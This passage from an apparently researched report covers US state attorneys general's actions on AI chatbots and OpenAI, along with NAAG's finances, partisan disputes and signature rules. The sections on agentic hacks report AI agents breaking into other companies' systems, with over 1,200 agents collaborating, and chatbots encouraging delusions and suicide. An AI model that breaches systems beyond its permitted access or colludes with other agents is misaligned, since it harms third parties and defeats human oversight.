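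The attorneys general wanted safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The list in 9to5Mac also includes independent audits, named executives responsible for safety, public logs of harmful outputs, and notices to users who had seen dangerous content. Companies were to keep decisions about revenue separate from decisions about safety. They had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these measures and were to meet with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*.

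There seems to be no public account of which companies, if any, made the commitments by the deadline, and a letter cannot compel them to answer. An Epoch Times story carried by California Insider reported that Google and Character Technologies had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment by publication, though they may still have replied to the attorneys general.

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states, seeking documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and older people, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). OpenAI promised to engage constructively with the attorneys general, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

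The size of the coalition is uncertain. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) refers to "several states", while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* gives 42 attorneys general. The December letter also had 42 signers, so the match might be a coincidence or the result of confusing the two groups.

Tom's Hardware lists sycophancy among the subjects of the subpoena, which is the best evidence of a link to the December letter. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* names New York and Colorado among the states leading the investigation, though they had signed the December letter without leading it. The letter probably helped offices agree on what to look into, but the deaths it described would have been reason enough to investigate without it.

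Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in early June, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to children and concealed serious risks. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups. Much of this is ordinary consumer protection law, under which a state must compare what a company told customers with what it sold them.

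California's suit of 16 November concerns the Hugging Face break-in instead. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). States, not NAAG, issued the subpoena and filed all of these suits.

### When AI agents broke into other companies' systems

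The break-in did not fit easily under consumer protection law because the direct victim was another company rather than an OpenAI customer. Johnson (2026) found in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that experts and lawmakers were debating whether to use the federal computer crime statute, Federal Trade Commission rules or new legislation, and that existing law gave no clear answer.

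The 15 Republican attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August also asked it not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama's attorney general, one of the 15, then subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

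The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September argued that state law was not enough. In a passage quoted by ABC News, they said they were working to hold the companies accountable under it, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters." They blamed the break-ins partly on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal and can lead it to take reckless shortcuts. They doubted that the companies, given their incentives, would fix the problem quickly enough themselves.

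According to the Illinois Attorney General, they asked that any federal law include:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and using consistent benchmarks
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are free from pressure to maximize profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people
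- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones

Connecticut Daily Intel also lists safeguards against anticompetitive behavior. The attorneys general also accused OpenAI of first playing down the break-in as the work of agents with a narrow testing goal, before outside researchers found that more than 1,200 agents had collaborated. That accusation of misleading the public is the closest the letter comes to a consumer protection case. Most of the requests concern how companies build and test AI before anyone buys it, and the one on superintelligence concerns foreign policy, where a state attorney general has no special authority.

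By then, others were also seeking federal rules. OpenAI itself was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, and senators were negotiating a bill. The attorneys general stood out more for insisting that states keep their own laws and help enforce the federal one.

The FRONTIER Act already offered the attorneys general an enforcement role in July, two months before their letter, so the letter cannot have caused that. Trahan's proposal to let stricter state laws stand came after the letter, but it also came about two weeks after her party won the House, which is at least as good an explanation. Her July summary of the bill includes federal oversight, outside audits and emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model, but no international agreement to slow AI development.

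## How money and party affect whom the association speaks for

Members' dues pay for only about a quarter of NAAG's running costs. According to NAAG's *2021 Annual Report* (2022), dues covered $3.1 million of its $12.1 million in operating expenses in 2021, and conference registrations and other fees covered $2.0 million. The other $7.1 million came from funds that NAAG holds, which grew largely out of settlements between states and companies. In 2021 and 2022, several Republican attorneys general objected to this arrangement and to what they saw as NAAG's drift to the left, and five of them quit the association.

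### Dues, settlements and repayable grants

NAAG sorts its members into eight groups by population to set their dues. It normally raises dues each year by 3% or the rate of inflation, whichever is higher. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2025) asked the state's governor and council for $34,160 for its 2026 dues, a year without an increase.

The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), NAAG's main critic, represents businesses that states sue. In a 2022 report, it put dues at about $70,000 per state. That is too high for an average, since dues of $3.1 million work out to about $55,000 for each of the 56 jurisdictions. ATRA cites an article about Alabama's departure, so the figure may be what Alabama paid.

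The tobacco settlement supplied the money for NAAG's Mission Foundation, and later settlements added more. A fund from the Volkswagen settlement, for instance, pays for document review software that attorneys general use in consumer protection cases. By the end of 2021, 36 offices had approval to use it.

Some of the funds also make grants for investigations and lawsuits. An office applying for a grant must describe its legal strategy, costs and expected result, according to ATRA. If the case settles, the office must repay the grant even if the settlement does not provide for repayment. Critics often call these grants loans, though an office whose case fails apparently owes nothing. NAAG's investigative funds spent $6.3 million in 2021.

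ATRA's best argument is that an attorney general with such a grant does not have to ask the state legislature for money, which weakens the legislature's control over what the office pursues. The grants help small offices join cases they could not otherwise afford, but the committees that oversee the funds are made up of attorneys general, and no legislature votes on the committees' decisions.

ATRA is less reliable on the sums. It reports that NAAG received $140 million from a verdict against lead paint makers in Rhode Island, but the state's supreme court threw out that verdict in 2008, and the Forbes article that ATRA cites is titled "The House Tobacco Built".

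### McKinsey and the $280 million

Critics' favorite example is the 2021 settlement with the consulting firm McKinsey over its work on opioid marketing. NAAG received $15 million after granting $7 million for opioid investigations, which makes it look as if it doubled its money. NAAG gives this breakdown:

- $7 million repaid the fund that had made the grants
- about $215,000 reimbursed states for the costs of the investigation
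- the rest, about $7.8 million, was for a public online archive of opioid industry documents

On these figures, NAAG got back what it had granted and took on a project with the remainder. Its accounts are consistent with a payment of that size, since settlement income rose from $5.0 million in 2020 to $19.3 million in 2021, but they have no separate line for the archive. Republican critics also complained that NAAG's $15 million was nearly double what some states received, and the breakdown does not resolve that complaint.

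The $280 million in assets that critics cited in 2022 is accurate. NAAG's unaudited accounts show $280.1 million at the end of 2021, of which NAAG held $164.6 million and the Mission Foundation $115.5 million. The foundation's tax filing for that year, in ProPublica's *National Association Of Attorneys General Mission Foundation Inc*, lists slightly more for the foundation, $117.5 million.

NAAG answers that it cannot use nearly 97% of the money in its funds for its own operations, but court settlements impose only some of the limits, and NAAG's Executive Committee sets others. At the end of 2020, $195.7 million of the $234.9 million in net assets came under "Board & Annual Spending Restrictions", a separate category from the $30.4 million in "Restricted Funds". Attorneys general could presumably loosen some of these restrictions themselves, so the 97% figure is a weak argument against returning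 money to the states.

More recent figures are incomplete. NAAG took in $7.7 million in 2022 and spent $23.3 million, according to Ballotpedia, so its revenue can fall well short of its spending in a year with few large settlements. The Mission Foundation had $111.4 million in assets at the end of 2024 and spent $6.1 million that year. Its filing shows that executive director Brian Kane earned $426,202 from related organizations in 2024, nearly twice what his predecessor, Chris Toth, earned in 2021. These filings leave out the money NAAG holds itself, so readers who want a newer combined total could check NAAG's 2025 annual report.

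### Five resignations and two letters

Ehrlick's *Montana AG to Pull Out of National Attorneys General Association* reports that every state attorney general belonged to NAAG until Alabama's Steve Marshall left in 2021. Marshall complained that NAAG had moved left and was using its resources against businesses. In May 2022, Ken Paxton of Texas, Eric Schmitt of Missouri and Austin Knudsen of Montana announced their departure in an open letter on Facebook. CEO Update's *GOP state attorneys general accuse national association of political bias* reports that they called the leftward shift "intolerable" and questioned how NAAG distributed settlement money. Mark Brnovich of Arizona left the same month.

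Much of the evidence of bias concerned NAAG's events. *Republican AGs Battle 'Woke' Law Enforcement*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, pointed to speakers from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a keynote speech by the brother of Democratic donor Tom Steyer, and efforts against conservative "misinformation" on social media. NAAG did set up a subcommittee on online hate, extremism and misinformation in 2021, as part of president Karl Racine's initiative against hate. That year's Capital Forum also featured three senior Biden administration officials, but this is weaker evidence because they ran agencies that attorneys general work with.

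NAAG said it was disappointed by the departures. Most Republicans stayed. Alan Wilson of South Carolina shared the departing members' concerns but wanted to reform NAAG from within. In a statement quoted by The Daily Signal, he said NAAG was working on too many important nonpartisan issues for him to leave, including Big Tech's impact on children.

On 24 May 2022, Daniel Cameron of Kentucky and seven other Republicans sent NAAG proposed reforms, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's blog, Regulatory Oversight. They wanted NAAG's presidency to alternate between the parties, and the president and president-elect to plan programs together. The party not holding the presidency would have a majority on the Executive Committee and chair the Finance Committee. The eight Republicans also said NAAG had sometimes kept Republicans off the committees that control its funds.

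The eight counted nine Democrats on the twelve-member Executive Committee, when Republicans held 27 of the 50 state attorney general offices. The Tennessee Star's *Tennessee AG Herbert H. Slatery III We Have No Intention of Withdrawing* (2022) reported a narrower Democratic majority of seven to five. The 2021 committee had eight Democrats, three Republicans and Leevin Camacho of Guam, so the eight may have been using the previous year's list.

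NAAG's members adopted most of these proposals in the December 2022 constitution, but not joint planning of programs. Kane later also discussed a management review in Regulatory Oversight's *Bipartisan Leadership and Reform at NAAG*.

The reforms did not settle the dispute over money. In September 2022, twelve attorneys general asked NAAG to discuss returning its assets to the states, according to ATRA's *State AGs Call on National Org to Return Funds to States*. They accepted that NAAG needed a reasonable operating budget but did not see why that required $280 million. ATRA supported them but wanted the money to go to state treasuries rather than attorneys general's offices. Utah and Montana later sued NAAG. The foundation's 2024 balance suggests that it had made no large-scale return of its share by then.

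### Which offices are still outside

There is no reliable public list of the offices that currently pay dues. New Hampshire stated in its 2025 request for dues that all 50 states were members, and Attorney General John Formella, who signed the request, was NAAG's president at the time. But that statement answered a standard question on a state form, and his office may have copied it from an earlier year.

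| State | Left | Signs of a return | Probable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 2021 | None known | Outside |
| Arizona | May 2022 | New attorney general, a Democrat, since January 2023 | Unclear, perhaps back |
| Missouri | May 2022 | Signed the August 2025 letter to AI companies; a staff member won a NAAG teaching award | Taking part again |
| Montana | May 2022 | None known; sued NAAG in 2023 | Outside |
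| Texas | May 2022 | None known | Outside, with a Democrat taking over in January 2027 |

NAAG's *National Association of Attorneys General Honors 2025 Award Winners* (2025) lists the Missouri award. The award shows that Missouri's staff take part in NAAG's work, but it does not quite prove that the office has rejoined.

Vermont's press releases refer to "52 attorneys general," but they don't establish how many belong to NAAG. Vermont may have taken the number from the tobacco settlement, which covers 52 jurisdictions (46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories), or four of the 56 attorneys general may be outside NAAG.

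New Hampshire receives about $40 million a year from the tobacco settlement, and its justice department told the governor that this money does not depend on NAAG membership. If the state left NAAG, it would lose training, and its part in coordinated cases would suffer.

### How many Republicans a letter needs

NAAG's policy letters are the hardest part of its work to call partisan. Each letter needs two sponsors from each party and 36 signatures. Before the 2026 elections, Democrats held 24 offices in the states and the District of Columbia. Even if all 24 and the attorneys general of all five territories signed, a letter needed seven Republicans from the states. A letter with 40 signatures, the lowest number on NAAG's recent list, must have had at least 11 such Republicans.

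The November elections weaken that protection. WilmerHale counts 29 Democrats and 22 Republicans from January 2027, leaving out the territories. The Democratic count includes Kansas, which Brown also lists as a Democratic gain. Brown adds that Alaska's incoming Democratic governor has named an attorney general, which would probably make the split 30 to 21.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Republicans needed if no territory signs | Republicans needed if all five territories sign |
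|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2027 | 24 | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| From January 2027 | 29 | 22 | 7 | 2 |
| From January 2027, if Alaska changes too | 30 | 21 | 6 | 2 |

These are minimums because they assume every Democrat signs. In the last case, one Republican would provide enough signatures, but the sponsor rule requires two. Democrats do not always agree, as Colorado's absence from the November 2025 letter showed, so sponsors of a letter on AI would be wise to seek eight or ten Republicans.

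Democrats still won't be able to adopt policy alone. Adding all six newly Democratic offices to the 26 that signed the September 2026 letter to Congress would give 32, four short of the 36 needed. Republicans face a harder task, since from January they will need at least nine Democrats even if every territory joins them.

From January, a long list of signatures will also be weaker evidence of support from both parties, because a letter with 40 names might include only five Republican attorneys general from the states.

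NAAG's rules for policy letters do not cover speakers, training or grants. The committees that oversee its funds decide by majority vote and do not need two votes from each party. In 2021 NAAG circulated 17 policy letters with support from both parties, on subjects such as robocalls and Instagram for children, while Republicans were objecting to its conferences. A Republican attorney general could therefore reasonably sign NAAG's letters and still object to how it spends its money.

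### What companies can get

NAAG's settlement money also lets it do without corporate sponsors. It accepts no donations, memberships or sponsorships from companies or lobbyists, and sells no exhibition space at its meetings. Without the $7.1 million from its funds in 2021, it would have had to more than triple its dues, cut its programs or find the money elsewhere. Companies' lawyers can still register for its public conferences.

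The Attorney General Alliance, a nonprofit separate from NAAG, gets most of its revenue from corporate sponsors. Meta, Amazon and TikTok were among the sponsors of its 2022 annual meeting, and companies reportedly had to give at least $10,000 to attend its meetings. The alliance began in 1982 as the Conference of Western Attorneys General, and by early 2024 it had 18 voting members and 51 active jurisdictions, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General*.

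Critics say this amounts to selling access to officials who may be investigating the sponsors. Toth made the accusation in his June 2022 resignation letter to attorneys general and called the Alliance a threat to their ethics. He was leaving the top job at a rival organization, but the conflict of interest exists regardless of his motives. The two organizations still cooperate, and they planned a joint meeting on AI and child exploitation for April 2024.

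Kelley Drye, which advises businesses, argues that both organizations let companies meet attorneys general before any enforcement action begins. These meetings can be useful because a company that learns dozens of offices are worried about its chatbot can fix it within weeks, while a lawsuit may take years. Small offices also have few people who understand how AI systems work, and they can learn from the developers. But paid access favors companies over the families of people harmed by chatbots, who are unlikely to sponsor a conference.

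The Attorney General Alliance's AI task force will test both arguments. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, lead it. According to the Alliance's *AI Task Force* page, the task force will identify new problems, develop basic safeguards for AI developers, and give attorneys general a standing forum for responding to developments. OpenAI and Microsoft support it, and Microsoft said it was "proud to join", according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Form Bipartisan Task Force To Support Guardrails Around AI* (2026). The article is dated April 2026 but describes the preemption fight of November 2025 as current, so the task force probably began that November.

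Company support has not obviously made its leaders more lenient. Jackson and Brown both led the November 2025 letter against federal preemption, and North Carolina also signed the September 2026 letter.
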